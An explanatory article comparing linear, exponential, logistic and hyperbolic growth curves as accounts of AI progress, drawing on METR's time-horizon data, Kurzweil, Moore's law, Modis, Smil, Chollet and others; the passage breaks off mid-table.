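# S-curves, Amara's law and the dispute over exponential accounts of AI change

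## Four growth curves and three things they can describe

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on the shape of a growth curve. Many forecasters describe AI progress as exponential, meaning that it doubles at regular intervals, and they warn that people who expect linear progress will be unprepared. Critics reply that technologies follow S-curves, in which growth starts fast, slows as it nears a limit and levels off. Others cite Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A fourth group holds that long-run growth has been faster than exponential.

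Much of the dispute is about a single chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human professionals on software tasks, then estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each AI system could complete with a 50 percent success rate. This length, called the "time horizon", had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to a later version of the same data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to a third possibility, that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

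### The curves and their formulas

In what follows, y is the quantity that grows, t is time and e is the constant 2.718.

**Linear growth** adds the same amount in every period: y = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b is the amount added. If someone puts $100 in a drawer every month, their savings grow linearly. The percentage growth falls each month because $100 is a smaller share of what is already there.

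**Exponential growth** adds the same percentage in every period: y = a·e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. METR's chart is much steeper. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 each year. They estimated a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings. People in experiments tend to underestimate such compounding, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

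**Logistic growth** is the standard S-curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of it. A rumour in a school spreads roughly like this. At first nearly everyone who hears it can pass it on to someone new, but later most listeners already know. Differentiating the formula gives the growth per period, r·y·(1 − y/K), and dividing that by y gives the percentage growth rate:

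r(1 − y/K)

The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling that is still unfilled. The percentage growth rate is 0.9r when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling, 0.5r at the midpoint and 0.1r at nine tenths. It falls from the start, but absolute growth rises until the midpoint, where it peaks at rK/4 per period. This peak is the inflection point, and after it the curve repeats its first half in reverse. Some S-curves are asymmetrical, such as the Gompertz curve, which has its inflection point at about 37 percent of the ceiling and takes longer over the final approach.

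A logistic curve's inflection point lies at half the curve's ceiling, so dating the inflection also implies a ceiling. Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the implied ceiling is roughly four hours. Horizons on METR's chart have since gone well past that. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still found an exponential rise in the data up to May 2026. These results count against Ge and colleagues' fit, but not against a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued doubling.

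METR also uses a logistic curve for a different purpose. For each AI system, Kwa and colleagues fitted one to the chance of success as tasks get longer and used it to estimate the system's time horizon. This curve doesn't track change over time, so it has no bearing on whether progress will level off.

**Hyperbolic growth** has a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date, T:

y = C / (T − t)

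The quantity y doubles whenever the time remaining until T halves. If T is sixteen years away, the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one. The percentage growth rate is 1/(T − t), which equals y/C, so it rises in proportion to y. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to data has to expect the pattern to break before T. The formula can still describe the years before the break fairly well.

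Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate rises. In Lifland and Jurkovic's version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. This is gentler than the formula above, but it also reaches infinity in a finite time. Their central estimate for the doubling time in March 2025 was 4.5 months, and if every later doubling is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into 45 months.

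The table compares the four curves by how many years each doubling takes. All four start at 1 and take one year to double for the first time. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Doubling | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 8 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 16 to 32 | 16 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
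| 32 to 64 | 32 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| 64 to 128 | 64 | 1 | never | 0.02 |

After four doublings, the logistic curve is only about two months behind the exponential one. After seven, the exponential curve has passed 100, a level the logistic curve never passes.

### What a logarithmic axis does

On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 minutes to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this axis because the natural logarithm of a·e^(rt) is ln a + rt, and the slope of the line is the growth rate, r. Linear growth becomes a curve that keeps getting flatter, while hyperbolic growth still curves upward.

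On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve has no visible S, even when growth is well on its way to stopping. It begins as a nearly straight line and bends until it is flat. Nothing marks the inflection point, where the slope is half of what it was at the start.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons in their data on a logarithmic axis and found that a straight line accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

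Logarithms also make the vocabulary confusing. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting curves. A "linear" trend in that analysis is therefore steady doubling, and an "exponential" one is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. When Epoch AI reports that time horizons sped up compared with a linear trend, it means that they grew faster than exponentially.

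"AI capability is growing exponentially" is not a definite claim until someone names the unit. METR's statistical method treats the logarithm of the horizon as the measure of a system's ability, much as a school test turns right and wrong answers into a score. On that scale, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of ability, so the same run of AI systems has improved exponentially in minutes and linearly in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, doubt that even the ability scale is evenly spaced. They re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and look the same on the chart. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown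 exponentially.

### Capability, adoption and payoff

Even when people on different sides agree on the units, they are often talking about different quantities. *Capability* is what AI systems can do. *Adoption* is how many people and firms use them, and how intensively. *Payoff* is what that use adds to the output of goods and services. All three can follow their own curves at the same time.

Suppose a courier firm has 100 drivers and a route-planning app (the figures are invented). The number of stops the app can put into a good order doubles every year, from 15 in the first year to 240 in the fifth. Its use by drivers follows an S-curve, with 3 of them using it in the first year, then 15, 50, 85 and 97. Each driver delivers 100 parcels in an eight-hour shift, spending two hours driving and six walking, ringing and waiting at doors. The best possible route saves half an hour of driving,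 so however good the app becomes, a driver has time for only about 7 percent more parcels. Drivers will just go home earlier, without delivering any more, until the depot manager loads more parcels onto each van.

Someone who extrapolated the number of stops to predict the number of parcels would be badly wrong. So would someone who saw an unchanged parcel count in the third year and concluded that the app had stopped improving. Amara's law is about a technology's effect, so it concerns adoption and payoff, and a chart of what AI systems can do is not enough to confirm or refute it.

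Some of these quantities have a ceiling by definition. The share of firms that use AI cannot pass 100 percent, so it must eventually flatten, though the amount of use per firm need not. Scores on a test marked in percent must flatten too. This is partly why METR measures task length, which has no upper limit. It also explains how Lifland and Jurkovic could use two shapes in one forecast without contradiction. They gave good odds to superexponential growth in time horizons and fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they assumed a maximum achievable score.

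In AI, the gap between capability and payoff was already visible when METR first published its chart. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) set out to explain why systems that beat humans on many tests were of so little help in people's daily work, and attributed this to poor reliability. The best systems of the time could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably do only tasks that take a few minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter when the required success rate was 80 percent instead of 50, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days. An employer who needs dependable work would therefore see the same exponential more than a year later.

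Test results and usefulness at work may also grow at different speeds. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one from OpenAI and 41 times the one from Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a measure of real work, but it doesn't fully support Naam's title, because the chart could still be right about the test tasks it covers.

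Claims about adoption need separate evidence. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, extends METR's trend to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year, but warns that checking the trend against later AI systems cannot show when customers will leave their software vendors.

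## The case for thinking in exponentials

People who defend exponential accounts of AI usually believe that technology compounds and that people reason badly about compounding. Psychologists have tested the belief about people's reasoning since the 1970s. The belief about technology is older than today's AI systems, and its best-known defender, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, based his case on the history of computers.

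### How people extrapolate

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In other words, people project a quantity that multiplies as if it grew by the same amount each period. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, adopts Stango and Zinman's definition.

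*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the classic experiment, which William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw an index of air pollution for five successive years, as numbers (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) or as a graph. Some guessed what the index would be five years later, and others guessed when it would reach 25,000 if nobody acted to stop it.

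Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five more steps lead to 22,026, the answer that *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives for the same series. Someone who instead added the last increase, 93, five times would get 613. The graph didn't improve participants' guesses. In some versions of the task, 90 percent of participants guessed less than half the correct figure, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

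The experiment has flaws. As Teichman and Zamir report, the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann pointed out that the numbers did not form a true exponential series and that pollution need not grow exponentially, so a low guess could come from a reasonable belief about pollution. They answer that later studies with other designs found the same underestimation. I would add that even better-designed experiments of this kind test only whether people can work out where compounding leads, while the argument about AI is usually over whether the compounding will continue. Someone who expects AI progress to slow may be bad at exponentials, or may have a reason to expect a ceiling.

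### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential" one. People who hold the intuitive view expect change to continue at about today's pace. He thinks experience reinforces this mistake because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

Kurzweil tells of a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he thought the rate doubled every decade. Ten years at twice today's rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to a hundred years of progress, so he expected the machines in 25 years. By the same calculation, the whole century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

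The 25 years ended in 2026 without the nanomachines. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure a "year of progress", and Kurzweil based its doubling rate on milestones in evolution and technology that he selected himself. His case is stronger for quantities that people can count. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and this time the public noticed.

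Kurzweil's explanation for all this is feedback: engineers use each generation of tools to build the next one. His model of computing has two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Both W and V therefore grow exponentially. Kurzweil also assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially, which makes the result superexponential. These results depend on the amount of new knowledge per year being proportional to computing power. If doubling the computing power brought only 1.4 times as much new knowledge per year, W would grow with the square of time and its percentage growth would keep falling.

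He also addresses the objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they exhaust their food. He replies that technology creates much of what it needs to grow, since better tools make further improvements possible, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it this century.

### When stacked S-curves make an exponential

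Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. But he claims that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit, and that the succession as a whole stays exponential.

This can happen, but only under a condition that is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and reaches its ceiling just as its successor appears. The table gives the best performance available at the end of each decade for three sets of ceilings.

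| Year | Each ceiling ten times the last | Each ceiling 10 higher than the last | Ceilings rise tenfold, then fourfold, then twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 400 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 40 | 800 |

When successive technologies have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, performance doubles about every three years on average, and the steps follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If each technology adds only 10, growth is linear and the steps follow a straight line on an ordinary chart. Growth in the last column flattens on a logarithmic chart, even though each new technology is a big improvement on the one before.

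For a series of S-curves to produce exponential growth, each technology's ceiling has to be a constant multiple of the last, and new technologies have to arrive at regular intervals. If each ceiling is m times the last and a new technology arrives every τ years, the doubling time is τ × ln 2 / ln m. With tenfold steps, the doubling time is about three years if a new technology arrives every ten years, and about six if one arrives every twenty.

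Kurzweil argues that computing power should grow by multiples because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a circuit that runs twice as fast and a design that does three times as much per cycle make a machine six times as powerful. But multiplying a fixed set of S-curves only raises the ceiling, so exponential growth can last only if new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues' model of AI capability, which multiplies S-curves, levels off.

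### Moore's law

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his account, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Over that time, engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

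Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chipmaker Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling every two years. Kurzweil called this trend, known as Moore's law, an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would then take over.

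Moore's law has lasted past that deadline, but it has slowed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fitted 54 billion transistors on its A100 in 2020. At Moore's pace, a chip of the same size would have held about 217 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of that year has 208 billion, but it joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the A100 and holding 104 billion. The number of transistors in a fixed area therefore took about four years to double.

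Computing also kept getting cheaper without the change of material that Kurzweil expected. Memory makers now stack their circuits in layers, but most of the gains for AI came from silicon chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, at lower numerical precision. Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. A top consumer graphics card of that year, Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 at the low precision that AI systems can use, a fiftieth of the prediction. That is still about seventeen doublings in 23 years from his fitted value for 2000, or one every sixteen months. Growth stayed exponential as Moore's law slowed, as Kurzweil predicted, but it did not accelerate as he expected.

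### The airspeed record

The airspeed record shows how a stack of S-curves can stop rising. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on how far S-curves ("sigmoids") help in forecasting AI, gives the record as an example of a technological S-curve and attributes it to three or four generations of technology. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record in 1906, at 41 km/h. Propeller planes raised it to 755 km/h by 1939, and then jets took over. In 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance jet flew at 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet has beaten that since.

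Between 1906 and 1976, the airspeed record doubled about every eleven years. At that rate, it would have reached about 85,000 km/h by 2026, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The jet had a potential successor in the X-15 rocket plane, which reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. But the X-15 never replaced the jet, because a bomber had to carry it into the air and its engine ran for only a minute or two.

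Improvements also compound less easily in aircraft than in computers. Because of air resistance, doubling an aircraft's speed takes roughly eight times the power, even before the extra drag and heating of supersonic flight. Few customers wanted to pay for more speed. Kurzweil's argument depends on a next technology that works and that somebody will fund, and seventy years of new aircraft technologies regularly replacing old ones did not guarantee either.

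### The argument applied to AI

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who previously worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo, published "Failing to understand the exponential, again" in September 2025. The trade news site PPC Land reports that he compared talk of an AI bubble to the early weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as remote long after the trend in cases had made it obvious.

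Schrittwieser relied on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He saw no slowdown in either and expected AI systems to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. His forecast matches METR's trend, in which a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 doubles every 207 days and reaches eight hours at the end of June 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already above eight hours, though with a very wide margin of error.

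The pandemic comparison is useful even though epidemics level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses an epidemic as its textbook S-curve, but in February 2020 the eventual flattening didn't help a hospital that had three weeks to prepare. An exponential forecast only has to hold for as long as the decision depends on it. The comparison is weaker on causes, because epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling and what would stop the growth, and nobody understands AI progress that well.

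Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, where Schrittwieser works, has made the same case in public. In a January 2026 interview, he spoke of a Moore's law for cognitive ability, with a doubling every 4 to 12 months depending on the measure, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026). Over three years, doubling every 12 months gives an eightfold increase, while doubling every 4 months gives a 512-fold one.

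A month later Amodei gave an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "We are near the end of the exponential". As SmarterX explains, he meant that AI systems were close to the top of every test pegged to human ability, not that progress was about to slow. He was most surprised by how few people had noticed. He predicted that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away. Anthropic sells AI and raises money on such expectations, which is a good reason to check the claims against outside data such as METR's.

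Others trust the trends because of their record. The blogger joelbkr says in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people who now extrapolate began as sceptics, made their own guesses and found that the lines were more accurate. This is a fair argument for starting from a trend, although people may remember the trends that held and forget ones that didn't, such as the airspeed record.

### Computing power and money

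Amodei explains the trend with what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he first wrote down in 2017. Under this hypothesis, AI systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power, on more and better data, for longer, and towards a goal that still works at larger scale. Stellar Moments reports that he also claims reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scored attempts at tasks, follows the same "log-linear" pattern as the earlier stage of training on text.

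In a log-linear relationship, each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to a system's score. Steady improvement therefore requires exponential growth in computing, which developers have supplied. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On METR's ability scale, steady gains correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

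Cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in computing. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it grows about 1.7-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 2.4 to 3 has to come from bigger budgets or longer training runs. Fortune (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest data-centre companies at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In February 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice what it spent in 2025.

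Spending on this scale cannot keep doubling for long. Starting from $500 billion a year, six annual doublings would bring it to $32 trillion, about the yearly output of the United States. It could keep doubling for longer only if AI enlarged the economy itself, as it does in forecasts of double-digit growth. Even Amodei spends more cautiously than his rivals, because a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic, Fortune reports. Exponential growth makes small errors in timing dangerous. If a company buys computing in the expectation that its revenue will grow tenfold a year, and the growth comes a year late, it receives a tenth of the income it planned for.

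If growth in computing is the main cause of AI progress, a slowdown in that growth would matter a great deal. For example, if it were the only cause and fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, METR's time horizon would still grow exponentially, but it would double about every fifteen months instead of every seven.

We also can't tell from the inputs what AI systems will be able to do. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity falls along a fairly straight line as models grow, but nobody could have used that line to predict the point at which a model would play good chess. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends also reasoning from the difficulty of the tasks: how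 much computing the brain uses for them, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to check whether a system has done them well.

Even if the budgets were settled for years ahead, a forecaster would have to guess how long researchers will keep finding new methods. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* separates what forecasters know, such as the cost of a data centre, from what they don't, such as how many more ways researchers will find around shortages of training data, or why more computing reliably improves AI systems. One Hacker News commenter called this passage the crux of the essay.

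## The case that real technologies follow S-curves

Kurzweil's argument depends on new methods continuing to arrive. His critics answer that anything that grows uses up what allows it to grow, such as customers or easy discoveries. Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, wrote in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves." He was replying to Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would make change too fast for people to follow.

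### Limited populations

In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published an equation for a population that cannot grow forever:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

The equation's solution is the logistic curve. In a field that can feed 1,000 rabbits, the ceiling K is 1,000, and the rabbits multiply more slowly as the field fills up. The equation also describes how a product spreads if people buy it after seeing that someone else has one.

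Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and got a very close match, despite two world wars. He thinks births fell because higher living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children, not because people ran out of food or space. A logistic curve can therefore fit well even when the slowdown wasn't caused by a shortage, and a forecaster can't tell from a good fit what the limit is or whether it could move.

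### One technology replacing another

A new technology often has a ready-made ceiling: the market of the technology it replaces. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assumed that a replacement, once under way, goes to completion, and that the percentage growth of the new technology's market share, f, is proportional to the share it has yet to win:

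df/dt = kf(1 − f), which gives f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

Here f/(1 − f) is the new technology's sales divided by the old one's, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the two are equal. On a logarithmic axis the ratio follows a straight line, so a forecaster can plot the first few years and extend the line to project the rest of the takeover. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the market multiplies the ratio by 81, from 1/9 to 9, which takes 4.4/k years.

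Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of replacements. They put the rise from 10 to 90 percent at about 9 years for detergent replacing soap in the United States, 42 years for open-hearth furnaces replacing Bessemer converters in steelmaking, and 56 years for margarine replacing butter, part of which was still a forecast when they wrote. But margarine reached only about three quarters of combined American sales, in the 1970s, and butter has outsold it again since the mid-2000s.

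Modis had a similar problem with energy. He used a 1988 chart in which wood, coal, oil and gas each gained and lost market share along such lines, with natural gas gradually replacing oil. Twenty years later, coal still held much of the share projected for gas. Modis called this gap a source of pressure on the system, which environmentalists would probably voice. But if every departure from a curve is interpreted as pressure to return to it, no data can show that the curve is wrong.

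### Physical limits and satisfied customers

Physics can limit how well a technology performs. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, the energy scientist Vaclav Smil calculates that intercontinental travel sped up from about 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 of 1958, or 5.6 percent a year. Airliners have hardly got faster since, partly because of air resistance, which also held back the airspeed record. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but airlines put only 14 into service. In his 2019 book *Growth*, Smil examines growth curves from bacteria to empires and argues that material growth on a finite planet has to end.

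The clock speeds of computer chips stopped climbing in the early 2000s because faster chips produced more heat than they could shed. Smil (2023), in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down*, reports that the best processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, by 23 percent a year until 2011, and by less than 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The size of atoms also limits how small chip parts can get, and Smil notes that a 2-nanometre connection would be only ten silicon atoms wide. However, "2-nanometre" is now a trade name for a manufacturing process, and the wires on such chips are several times wider than 2 nanometres. The parallel chips that AI developers use improved much faster than the processors in Smil's figures.

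Growth can stop because people have enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the iPod as an example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He writes that the memory of a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have made it 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256 because few people needed to carry more. Modis expected demand for computing power to fade in the same way, but AI companies' spending has so far risen.

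Training data may be the next limit. Duke University's *The AI Bottle* (2026) cites estimates that AI developers could exhaust the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. How much this would slow AI depends on whether developers can replace that text, for example with text from other AI systems or practice on tasks that a computer can score.

### Research that gets harder

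Progress can also slow without a ceiling, if each step costs more than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep growth exponential forever. To check this against Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, weighted by the share that went to semiconductors. They divided the total by the pay of college graduates to get the number of researchers it could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8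 percent a year.

How far research productivity fell depends on which spending counts as chip research. Across the industry, it fell 8-fold under the narrowest definition and 26-fold under the broadest. If the records leave out more of the early spending than of the later spending, the true fall was smaller. But Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and it fell 41-fold for the American economy as a whole between the 1930s and the early 2000s.

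Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects that nobody should expect exponential growth by default. Doubling the density of a modern chip is a far bigger step than doubling that of a 1970s chip, so we should expect it to take more people.

Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, and the difficulty had depended only on how far chips had already come, there would still have been about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase instead of a three-millionfold one. Growth would have slowed a great deal but not followed an S-curve, because each doubling would have taken 14 percent longer than the last, with no level at which doublings stopped. On this evidence, growth stops being exponential when research budgets stop growing.

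### The complexity brake and self-improving AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to AI in 2011. They called it the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

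AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to copy brains, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen did not expect human-level AI by 2045. AI developers have since made a lot of progress building from scratch, by training systems on data without a detailed theory of thought. The brake may well apply to brain science, but it has slowed AI much less than Allen's argument implied.

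In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) asked what would happen to an AI that does AI research and uses the results to improve itself. He began by simulating a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each had 100 units of effort to use on the most valuable combination of discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

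Chollet concluded that research gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. He thinks the history of science fits this, since physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, despite far greater resources.

Chollet assumes that each discovery the self-improving AI makes is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The total value of its discoveries then approaches a limit, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The AI's research speed levels off with that total while its discoveries keep getting smaller, so its progress falls towards zero. He returned to the theme in 2017, arguing that self-improving systems meet growing friction.

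Chollet's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. In the simulation, impact did not fall by a constant factor. It fell by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second, but by only 21 percent from the second to the third. The simulation also fixes the number of discoveries in advance. Chollet grants that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply of discoveries were unlimited, and that an AI could improve exponentially for a while if the supply were large. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a milder kind of friction, in which an AI's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Growth would then be slightly faster than linear and never stop.

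### Exponential framing as a bias

Some critics call exponential framing a bias. Brooks's 2017 essay lists "exponentialism" as one of seven errors. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him describing it as the mistake of arguing, without good grounds, that another process will behave like Moore's law.

One way to make this mistake is to pick a series that happens to be rising fast. Smil's essay for IEEE Spectrum lists technologies that modern life depends on but that improve slowly. American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950, and the fuel economy of new American cars rose by 2.5 percent a year between 1973 and 2014. These examples show that Moore's law is a poor guide to technology in general, but they don't support the S-curve, because steady growth of 2 percent is still exponential. Chollet makes a related complaint in the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*,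 where he says that counting published papers measures the resources that science consumes.

Lists of historic milestones leave even more room for choice, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. A central chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book used milestones that Modis had collected, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis found that an exponential curve fitted to them predicted the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while a logistic curve predicted the next one in 2033. He later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared. He had also wondered whether milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better.

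The start date matters too. A chart of neural networks that begins in 2012, when they overtook other methods of labelling images, shows almost uninterrupted success. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, starts in 1943 with the first computational models of neurons and describes decades of slow research in which people declared the idea dead many times. He says once a technology works in the laboratory, a gold rush often follows, with major refinements every six months or so. Someone who extrapolates from the gold rush alone will expect too much.

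Brooks also accuses promoters of using bold promises to sway investors. That is a reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and people can also build a reputation by being skeptical.

The clearest error is fitting a curve with no upper limit to a score that has one. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, published four charts of AI test scores with exponential curves drawn through them. Splained points out in *Large language models are not improving exponentially* that all four scores are percentages. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores had risen from about 12 to about 94 percent. The fitted curve reached 100 percent at the end of 2025, where it abruptly went flat on Mollick's chart. It also ran above the scores of the eight latest models, whereas a well-fitted curve has points on both sides. Judging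 by eye, Splained thinks a straight line would fit better and a logistic curve better still.

Another chart showed scores on GDPval, the test of professional work that Schrittwieser also relied on. The five scores lay close to an exponential curve with a doubling time of 237 days. But the curve stood at 87 percent on 5 March and would have passed 100 percent around 21 April. The scores could not follow it beyond that point, because they measure how often AI systems beat human experts.

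Splained concludes that the charts are evidence of slowing, logistic improvement in AI. This goes too far, because the ceiling belongs to the test. Fisher and Pry's ratio helps here, with right answers in place of new sales and wrong answers in place of old ones. Suppose the ratio doubles with every new model:

| Model | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
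| 1 | 1 | 50% | |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 13 |
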